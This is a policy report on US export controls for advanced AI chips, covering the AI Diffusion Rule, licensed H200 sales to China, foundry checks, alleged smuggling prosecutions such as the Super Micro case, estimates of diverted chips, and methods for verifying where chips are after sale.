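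The confusion came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes three tiers. Broadly, 18 close allies could buy almost freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and restricted countries faced a presumption of denial.

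The rule also created the first US export control on model weights. It applied to the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not to open-weight models. The reasoning was presumably that a rival that can copy the weights no longer needs the chips used to train the model.

Nvidia and Oracle attacked the rule as soon as it came out, arguing that buyers in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. They also objected to the paperwork and to caps on sales to countries friendly to the United States. Defenders thought only a worldwide rule could stop diverters from moving to the next uncontrolled country. BIS argued at the time that countries willing to accept security conditions would still get the best models and large clusters of chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

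The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026, BIS formally removed the rule, including its tiers and its control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule might not have stopped the Shanghai server. Its defenders can point out that when Gigabyte shipped the server in late 2025, BIS was not enforcing any general licence requirement for Malaysia, which was the gap they had warned about. However, the rule had an exception for small orders, of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s. Even at 40,000 TPP per chip, the server's 72 Blackwell chips come to only 2.9 million. A Malaysian buyer that hid its connection to China could probably have used the exception. The worldwide rule was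 better suited to preventing large, visible clusters in the wrong place than to stopping a small order from a buyer determined to divert the chips.

### Licensed sales to China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It does not cover Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips.

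An applicant must meet several conditions. Exports of the product to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of the number shipped to US customers for use in the United States, and they must not delay US orders or use factory capacity needed to fill those orders. An independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The Chinese customer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the applicant must give BIS a list of remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

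These conditions protect against different things. The cap limits how much computing power China can gain relative to the United States, but the number of chips allowed rises with US sales. If US customers have received 400,000 units, China can have 200,000. Testing guards against mislabelling by confirming that the chip is no more powerful than the exporter claims, but it doesn't show who uses the chip. Only the checks on remote users directly address diversion, and the Chinese buyer carries them out. The rule therefore relies on a party whose interests may differ from the US government's more than those of anyone else involved. BIS promises to confirm "relevant elements" of the applicant's certifications, but checking the tenants of a data centre in China would be difficult without Chinese help.

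Oddly, the policy also treated Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries more strictly than their operations in China. A company in Beijing could hope for a licence to receive H200s at home, while its Singapore subsidiary still faced a presumption of denial. A&O Shearman's summary suggests that the November rule may have narrowed this difference.

For months, the policy led to almost no deliveries. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported in May 2026 that ten companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each but had received none. The companies had held back after guidance from the Chinese government, which was reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through the United States so Washington could collect a 25% charge.

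In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported the first deliveries that Beijing had approved in August and added that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

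The licences covered many more chips than these deliveries suggest. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 BIS approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship, or about 26%. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, accounted for 272,000 of them. A congressional committee published the figures in November. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. Commerce replied that its January rule added significant security requirements.

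Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from licensed sales of its Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October. In November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong and needed Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. The $2.4 billion cannot be the revenue from those 600,000 chips, because that would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of the normal price. It is therefore still unclear how many H200s Chinese companies can use, though several large internet companies reportedly have about 10,000 each.

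### Licences for five more countries

The rule of 19 November 2026 requires new licences for chips sent to or moved within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Reviewers consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

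Exports to recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States do not need a licence if the exporter files a monthly report. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the transaction date. It is due on the first working day of the following month, so BIS may learn of a shipment only after it has arrived. That is still much sooner than in the Gigabyte case, where a year passed.

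The exemption makes sense if US companies are easier to investigate and punish, but it also gives diverters a reason to pose as US companies. The shell-company experiments suggest that this is not difficult, and a company with a certificate from Delaware may still have its headquarters abroad.

The rule requires a licence for exports to the United Arab Emirates unless every party to the transaction is a pre-approved entity. Applicants there have had a presumption of approval since a July 2026 rule gave the country more favourable treatment. A Malaysian buyer without a US parent therefore faces a less certain review than an Emirati one, even though chips can be diverted from either country. The difference probably reflects diplomacy as well as risk.

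### Checks on chip factories

Export controls on finished chips don't help much if a company barred from buying them can have its own chips made abroad. Most chip designers own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List, and found a chip that TSMC had made. Reuters reported that the chip matched one TSMC had produced for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025 and tightened its rules for foundries in the same week.

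The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that foundries found such orders hard to catch because they relied largely on what the designer told them about a chip's performance. Contracts often prevented foundries from examining the design file, and even that file may not reveal how powerful the finished product will be. An earlier red flag applied to chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, so a designer could order a chip with slightly fewer transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful.

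The 2025 rule reversed the starting assumption. A foundry must presume that a logic chip made with an advanced process is a controlled AI chip, wherever it is going, unless one of three things is true:

- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets BIS's criteria for an authorised one.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the restricted countries, and attests that it has too few transistors to be a concern.
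- A packaging company approved by BIS gives the same attestation.

This is a better test because it depends less on the customer's honesty. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it uses, and it can check the number of transistors with the packaging company.

The November 2026 rule removed the two attestation routes for designers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, the countries of most concern to BIS, including the five newly controlled ones. These designers generally need approval or authorisation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung then halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences.

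The change also affects designers with no known connection to China. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify as authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually. An honest start-up may lose months, which is a serious delay for a company with one product and limited cash.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

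Critics of export controls most often point to China's chip industry when they argue that refused customers turn to rival suppliers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made this argument for years. Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China* reported that in July 2025 he was calling export controls a failure and warning that they could push countries to develop alternatives. The main beneficiary would be Huawei, whose engineers gain experience and whose software improves with use.

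Similar reasoning influenced the H200 policy. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, US officials came to believe that selling China somewhat older chips could slow its push for chip independence while still denying it the newest ones.

Supporters of export controls usually reply that China wants independence from US chips whatever the United States does. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign firms as domestic ones become more capable. On this view, US sales would fill China's shortage of advanced chips until it could do without US supply. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and expert witnesses at a congressional hearing in January 2026 rejected the idea that China was about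 to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that US chips would help it catch up.

In 2026 the United States relaxed its controls, which partly tested the hope that selling H200s would slow China's drive for chip independence. If Chinese companies had turned to domestic chips only because they could not get Nvidia's, Nvidia's sales should have recovered quickly. Instead, Beijing discouraged purchases and kept hundreds of thousands of chips out of the mainland, while James reported that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market. This is fairly strong evidence that selling H200s would not slow that drive.

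It is weaker evidence about whether the original controls sped up that drive. Four years of restrictions may have convinced Beijing that US supply was unreliable and given Huawei time to develop products customers could tolerate. Lifting the controls in 2026 would not undo either effect. Supporters of the objection can reasonably say that the relaxation came too late to test their claim.

Market share is also a poor guide to what China has gained. Suppose that without controls Chinese companies would buy 100 units of computing power from abroad and 20 at home, and that with controls they buy 10 abroad and 50 at home. The domestic share rises from 17% to 83% and domestic production more than doubles, but total computing power halves from 120 units to 60. The controls would have sped up Chinese chipmaking while slowing Chinese AI.

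The figures are invented, but China still appears to be short of advanced chips. Companies applied to ship 3.4 million in six months, although some applications may have been inflated or speculative. Chinese designers were also still sending work to TSMC and Samsung in November 2026. They would have less reason to do so if domestic factories could make the same chips as well and as cheaply.

The disagreement is largely about timing. The controls probably reduce the computing power available to Chinese companies now but strengthen a rival chip industry later. People who expect the next few years of AI development to be decisive will tend to accept that trade, while people who expect a long commercial competition have more reason to worry about the customers Nvidia has lost. Guaranteed demand from Alibaba and Tencent will help Chinese chip factories less if controls on chipmaking equipment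 keep them from buying the machines they need.

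## How controlled chips have reached forbidden buyers

A Chinese company that cannot get enough chips from domestic factories or licensed imports can try to buy Nvidia chips through someone else. Since November 2025, US prosecutors have announced several cases in which they say this happened. Most of the charges remain unproven, so the accounts below are allegations except where a defendant has pleaded guilty. The court papers describe what each check examined and why the order passed anyway.

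### The Super Micro case

The largest case concerns servers that Super Micro, a Californian company, builds with Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president for business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

The indictment summarised in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang told executives of a South-East Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled these in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Nobody involved had a licence to send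 them there.

Company-1 ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth, a fifth of the two-year total, went to China in about three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. They give no figure for diversion outside those weeks. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to introduce worldwide licensing on 15 May, may explain the hurry.

Super Micro first had to approve each allocation of servers internally, and the defendants allegedly supplied false documents naming Company-1 as the end user. As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough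 data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

Super Micro's auditors inspected the machines in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the real servers had already left for China and the auditors saw non-working replicas. Chang allegedly managed access to the site and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

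In December 2025, the US Commerce Department did its own inspection of Company-1's purchases. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies by moving labels and serial-number stickers, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. Prosecutors say Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

The compliance team noticed that something was wrong, and its holds were the right response to a fast-growing customer that might have had nowhere to run the machines. But a hold only works if the people who want the sale can't lift it, and here those people allegedly included a board member. The later checks depended on things the suspects could control, such as leases, warehouse access and the choice of auditor. A replica machine can also pass a count of boxes and serial numbers, though it would fail if an inspector asked to see it run.

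The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that Company-1 supplied one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025. Losing a customer of that size would hurt any sales department, which is a good reason for someone outside the department to review the account.

Super Micro is not a defendant and says it was a victim. AP reports that the company said the alleged conduct violated its policies and compliance controls. Its independent directors have opened an investigation. Singapore is also investigating, and Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that the country's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November 2026 of limited cooperation from the company, which says it has been responsive.

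The case against the three men is still open in December 2026:

- Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November 2026 and says it requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027.
- Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). He is free on a $5 million bond and due in court on 3 May 2027.
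- Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan.

Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the central account is true, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew or did.

### Buyers with no obvious use for the chips

The other schemes needed no help from inside a server maker. In Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in 2025 in a case that came out of Operation Gatekeeper, a federal campaign against chip smuggling. Hao Global was founded in 2014 but was inactive until October 2024, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Operating from a vacant office suite, it then began buying Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina. By May 2025 it had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth.

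A sale from North Carolina to Texas is not an export, so the supplier did not need an export licence. Hsu had also acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without one. The shipping papers described the goods as ordinary computer equipment, and the route ran through Singapore and Malaysia.

As with a nominee, the payments were the best clue to the real buyer. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney describing a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". Companies and individuals with ties to China wired more than $50 million to pay for the scheme. Prosecutors estimate that they stopped about $100 million worth of chips from leaving the US, but that about $50 million worth reached China. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026.

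When prosecutors announced Hsu's plea, they also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan in related schemes. Gong allegedly hired workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. An undercover agent watched them do it at a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. As of December 2025, both men were in custody awaiting further proceedings.

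In the Tampa case, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, ostensibly a property company, bought AI chips bound for China. EconoTimes reports that the company had never completed a property deal. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* describes charges against four people in November 2025 over hundreds of chips, with false contracts and payments wired from China. One of the four had allegedly supplied chips to the others through his own company. An order for data-centre chips from a property company gives a seller reason to ask what they are for.

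Greg Lui had a computer company, Earthmade Computer. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest near Los Angeles on 1 October 2026, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. He allegedly bought them in 2023 and 2024 and sent them through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, to which they could be exported without a licence at the time.

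One order in the indictment shows that a buyer's signed assurance is weak evidence of where servers will end up. STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026) reports that in January 2024 Lui allegedly told a co-conspirator that a Malaysian company wanted 70 servers, and attached a form in which the company acknowledged the US restrictions on resale. He then ordered 27 of them for $7.6 million. Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges* reports that these went to Kuala Lumpur, and that a later email to a Malaysian official allegedly confirmed they had been shipped on to a buyer in China. The charges against Lui are still pending.

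On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's Blackwell B300 chips entered China. As in the other pending cases, no court has yet tested the figure.

### The $170 million order that failed

In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, in the name of a Thai company, ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware company for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, but the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that they were.

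In January 2024 English paid more than $20 million towards the order. Then, while arranging a compliance review by email, he asked the seller to add two associates, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, to the conversation. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that US companies could not sell to end users headquartered there. It also found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in.

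The reviewer noticed who was taking part in the deal and who was missing from it. Neither fact was in the documents English had signed, and checking these facts took no special technology. In February the chipmaker tried to verify the end user in Thailand but could not, and the sale did not go through.

The defendants had made a clumsy mistake, so this case doesn't prove that ordinary reviews catch careful smugglers. But the second review did not depend on that mistake. It placed the burden of proof on the buyer, as BIS's guidance does, and a missing answer counted against the sale even though nobody had proved where the servers were going. The seller also had to be willing to stop a sale for which it had already received $20 million.

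In April 2024 English allegedly tried again, using a different Thai company and another signed certificate to order another 500 servers. That order also failed. A buyer who is refused can come back under another name or go to a seller that has not heard of the first attempt. Prosecutors charged the three men only in March 2026, more than two years after the first review. Zheng was in custody that month, and Kelly and English had surrendered. No one had been convicted in the case when prosecutors announced it.

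The Justice Department does not name the seller. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* infers that it was probably Super Micro. If so, Super Micro's checks stopped one set of buyers but failed to stop another. The most obvious difference is that English and his associates were outsiders, while Company-1 allegedly had senior people inside the seller working to get its orders approved. The chip maker's own attempt to find the end user would be especially valuable in a case like Company-1's, because a server maker's executives can't lift a hold placed by the chip maker.

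### The pattern in the US cases

The last column gives the earliest sign of diversion in the published accounts, which may not be how the government first learned of it.

| Case | Declared buyer | Transit country or region | Alleged false statement | Point of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | A South-East Asian company | Taiwan, then South-East Asia | The company would use the servers itself | The seller's compliance team held shipments, but insiders had the holds removed |
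| Houston | Hao Global, a dormant Texas company | Singapore and Malaysia | The shipments held ordinary computer equipment | Commerce agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta |
| Tampa | Janford Realtor, supposedly a property firm | South-East Asia | The contracts and shipping papers described genuine trade | Federal investigation after exports had begun |
| Los Angeles area | Companies outside China | Malaysia and Singapore | The end users were in permitted countries | An email to a Malaysian official after resale |
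| Thailand order | Two Thai companies | Thailand, as planned | The Thai companies were the end users | The seller and the chip maker, before shipment |

Hsu's guilty plea covers the Houston scheme, and Sun's covers his part in the Super Micro one. The other descriptions remain allegations.

In all five cases the buyer ordered under a company name, so a search of a business register would have shown little. The weak points were what the company did, who paid and whether it had a place to run the machines. Most of the false statements were about the user or the destination, which laboratory tests of the chips would not reveal.

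The transit countries mattered because a sale there usually needed no licence at the time. The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand lets officials ask the questions a seller neglected. It would not necessarily have stopped Hao Global, which bought its chips inside the United States. An official who relied on Company-1's false leases could also have made the same mistake as the seller.

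Court cases are a skewed sample, though, because smugglers are more likely to end up in court if they make mistakes, quarrel with their partners or attract attention. The absence of a successful method from the table is therefore weak evidence that it is rare.

### Estimates of how many chips got through

The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they had no customs records to count from and instead extrapolated from public reports of smuggling to unreported smuggling.

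Converting chip counts to dollars allows a rough comparison with other figures. The 27 servers in the Los Angeles indictment cost about $282,000 each, or about $35,000 a chip if each server held eight chips, a common arrangement. At that price, 140,000 chips would cost about $4.9 billion.

A much lower figure circulated in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* reports a belief that smugglers brought in about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in 2025. The article doesn't explain where the number comes from. At the same price, this would be fewer than 30,000 chips. The figure looks low if the Super Micro indictment is accurate, since the $510 million alleged there over three weeks would be about half of the year's total.

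At $282,000 a server, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers, or 14,500 chips. Some of these servers held newer and more expensive chips, but even at twice that average price, the total would be about 7,200 chips. In three weeks of 2025, this one alleged scheme would therefore have moved close to the minimum that Grunewald and Fist gave for all of 2024. This makes the bottom of their range hard to believe for 2025, though it doesn't show that their median was right.

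The prosecutions give another partial measure. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds up four of the cases, but its total seems to include the Houston chips that agents stopped. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments spoke of "billions of dollars" of chips and 17 defendants in six investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. That article concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has not been charged. Prosecutors have an interest in large numbers, and an attempted purchase can count towards a charge even if no chips reach China.

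The median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips equals about 16% of the 879,000 chips that BIS later approved for China, few of which had arrived by the summer of 2026. In 2024 the main chip Nvidia could lawfully sell in China was the H20, which has a total processing performance of about 2,400, compared with the H100's 15,800. If the smuggled chips were all H100s, they had as much raw computing power as about 920,000 H20s. This comparison somewhat undervalues the H20 because it ignores the chip's fast memory, but counting chips alone would understate how much computing power smuggling added.

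Smuggling's share of China's total AI computing power is harder to estimate, because nobody has published a reliable count of all the chips in the country, including Chinese-made chips, lawful imports, old stock and smuggled chips. If the total were equivalent to one million H100s (an invented figure), 10,000 smuggled H100s would be 1% of it, 140,000 would be 14% and 300,000 would be 30%. The existing estimates don't show whether smuggling is a minor supplement or one of China's main sources of computing power.

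Even the lowest figure could matter a great deal to a single user. Ten thousand H100s in one place would be 13 times the limit the November rule sets for remote access by customers headquartered in China.

### Nvidia's argument that smuggled data centres don't work

Nvidia has long argued that large-scale smuggling makes little practical sense. Its spokesman John Rizzo, quoted by Maruccia, said in 2025 that data centres are so large and complex that smuggling is "extremely difficult and risky". Nvidia also refuses to support or repair restricted products. In December 2025 it called reports of such schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling $2.5 Billion of AI Tech*. After the Super Micro indictment, it told AP that diversion was "a losing proposition across the board".

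Thousands of chips are useful for training a large model only if the owner can link them, cool them and replace the ones that fail. A smuggler who delivers irregular batches of different chips, months late and without a warranty, is a poor supplier for such a project. The 32 chips that agents stopped in Atlanta would have filled only four ordinary servers.

But the argument is weaker for the larger cases, which involved complete servers, because the seller had already done the difficult work of assembling them. Company-1 also kept ordering for two years, and its customers would presumably have stopped paying if they could not get the machines to run. The Gigabyte server that Bloomberg traced to Shanghai was in a data centre, and Tom's Hardware reports that B300s are in use in China Telecom's network, although it does not say how many.

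A buyer that can't get its chips repaired faces higher costs but can keep using the ones that still work. If 10% fail each year and none are fixed, about 73% still work after three years (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A buyer with no lawful source of comparable chips may well accept those losses, or order spares at the start.

None of this proves that a very large smuggled data centre exists. Prosecutors say the Super Micro servers went to several end customers in China, and 14,500 chips spread among many buyers would be less useful for training a single large model than the same number in one building. They could still run existing models for many users, which depends less on linking all the chips together. Nvidia's claim is therefore more plausible for the biggest training clusters than for anything smaller.

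Nvidia is a witness in the investigations. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* reports that prosecutors have asked it for information about the diverted Super Micro servers. On 1 December 2026, Jensen Huang said in remarks prepared for lawmakers that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. That could be true even if many chips were diverted, because it depends on what Nvidia believed. Nvidia's refusal to repair restricted products may make it a little harder for the company to learn of diversion, since the owner of a broken smuggled server has no reason to send it the serial number.

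## Verifying where chips are after the sale

There are two ways to find out where a chip is after delivery: an inspector can visit, or the chip can report its location automatically. Inspectors can open racks and question staff, but they can visit only a few sites. Automatic reports can cover every chip every day, but only if the owner keeps the chips connected.

### Sending someone to look

BIS calls its visits end-use checks. It may carry one out before granting a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be. US officials have no police powers abroad, so they normally need consent from the host government and the company, which means the company knows they are coming.

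*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out how inspections of data centres should work. The company first provides its licence, its end-use statement, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will guide the inspectors. On site, the inspectors check the guides' credentials, compare a random sample of chips with the list, look for disturbed labels and confirm that the machines run. They then photograph the equipment and file a report. Several of these precautions respond to the Super Micro case, in which dummy servers allegedly passed for real ones.

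A fairly small sample is enough to detect a loss if many chips are missing. If 10% of a site's 2,000 chips are missing, checking 30 serial numbers at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%.

A supplier's audit follows much the same steps, but the supplier has an interest in keeping the customer. Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* reports that Nvidia told the US government its inspections of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation, had found the company's hardware in place. Bloomberg's analysis of trade records then suggested that Nvidia's tally had left out 50,000 chips sold to Megaspeed through Nvidia's hardware partners. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but would not say how many chips it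 found.

In November 2026 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, according to *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware). *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren calling this a lie at a hearing on 3 December. She also pointed to reports that some of the chips had turned up in Shanghai. Huang told the hearing that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after its inspectors could not get access to some shipments, according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026). He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

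Nvidia's inspectors may have counted the chips correctly at every site they visited but, if Bloomberg is right, they checked their counts against the wrong total. BIS could easily make the same mistake, because its licence and export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many should be in a given building today.

### How many sites to visit

Suppose 5% of sites no longer have their chips and inspectors visit 20 sites at random. Each site they visit has a 95% chance of still having its chips, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The inspectors therefore have about a 64% chance of finding at least one site with missing chips. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 visits. The total number of sites hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the number of visits.

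Inspectors can find one bad site and still miss most of the others. If 50 out of 1,000 sites no longer have their chips, 20 random visits will find one of the 50 on average, but each of those 50 sites has only a 2% chance of being visited.

The 64% also assumes that every visit to a bad site exposes it. With advance notice, a diverter can borrow chips from another site, set out replicas or produce papers explaining the gap. If *p* is the share of bad sites, *s* the chance that a visit to one exposes it and *n* the number of visits, the chance of finding at least one is

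1 − (1 − *p* × *s*)ⁿ.

| Chance that a visit exposes a bad site | 20 visits | 60 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 95% |
| 50% | 40% | 78% |
| 20% | 18% | 45% |
| 10% | 10% | 26% |

Twenty visits that diverters cannot prepare for uncover more diversion than 60 visits in which they usually fool the inspectors. An agency with few inspectors should therefore probably shorten the notice it gives and test whether the machines work before it adds more visits of the old kind. Choosing sites by risk also helps. In a group where 20% of sites have lost their chips, 20 fully effective visits would find at least one such site about 99% of the time. Some visits should still be random, because diverters can learn what makes a site look risky.

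Blocking a visit should also have a consequence. If inspectors simply move on to the next site on the list, the sites most worth inspecting drop out of the sample.

### Cheaper substitutes for a visit

Avellar and Grunewald suggest video inspections for sites where flying an auditor out is not justified. Staff carry a camera through the building while an auditor tells them where to go, which rack to open or what code to hold up. The unpredictable instructions make it harder to pass off a recording as live video, but software that generates convincing video in real time is a growing threat. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as less effective than a visit.

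Another of their proposals is for BIS to pick serial numbers at random from a register and give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy or similar office, which would check them and send them back. Data centres already swap out faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s, operators replaced about 0.45% a year, so a few extra removals would not be much of a burden.

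A well-organised diverter might get one chip back before the deadline, since a direct flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes less than six hours. Returning 30 chips from different servers in time would be much harder. Embassy staff would also need training to recognise a replica or a swapped label.

All these methods check places and chips that the inspector already knows about. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, relied heavily on such inspections in its early years. Avellar and Grunewald cite this as one reason the agency missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A chip inspector who visits only the addresses on export licences would likewise miss chips kept elsewhere.

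### Measuring distance by delay

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a question quickly. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Suppose the signed reply arrives *t* seconds after the question left. In that time the signal has covered the distance *d* between them twice, and it cannot have travelled faster than light, whose speed is *c*. So 2*d* is at most *c* × *t*, and

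*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2.

Light travels about 300,000 km a second. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a message is sent to it, the chip is at most 1,500 km away (300,000 × 0.01 / 2). If the signal went through ordinary optical fibre, where light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, the limit falls to about 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit holds whatever the signal travelled through.

Shanghai is about 3,700 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal needs at least 25 milliseconds to go there and back. A chip that answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Shanghai. Near a border, the test has to be stricter. The southern tip of China is only about 850 km from Bangkok, so a landmark in Bangkok would need a reply within about 5.5 milliseconds to rule China out. Routers and signing also take time, and every 2 milliseconds they use adds 300 km to the maximum distance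 the chip could be from the landmark, so landmarks need to be close to the data centres they check.

Several landmarks together narrow the area further, because the chip must lie within range of all of them.

The test can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away, because anyone can delay a reply and networks often do so by accident. A chip that takes 80 milliseconds to answer might be in Shanghai, or it might be in Malaysia, on a congested line or with an owner who delayed the reply. A fast reply clears the chip, but a slow one only gives the inspector a reason to ask questions. A rule based on delay therefore has to make the owner show that the chip is in a permitted place, because the government cannot use delay to show that it isn't.

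Some proposals go further and use the delay to estimate the chip's distance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining estimates from several landmarks to locate the chip. This is more precise but easier to fool, because it assumes a typical connection. Avellar and Grunewald warn that slow routes and unusually fast private lines can both distort the estimate, though neither can break the limit set by the speed of light.

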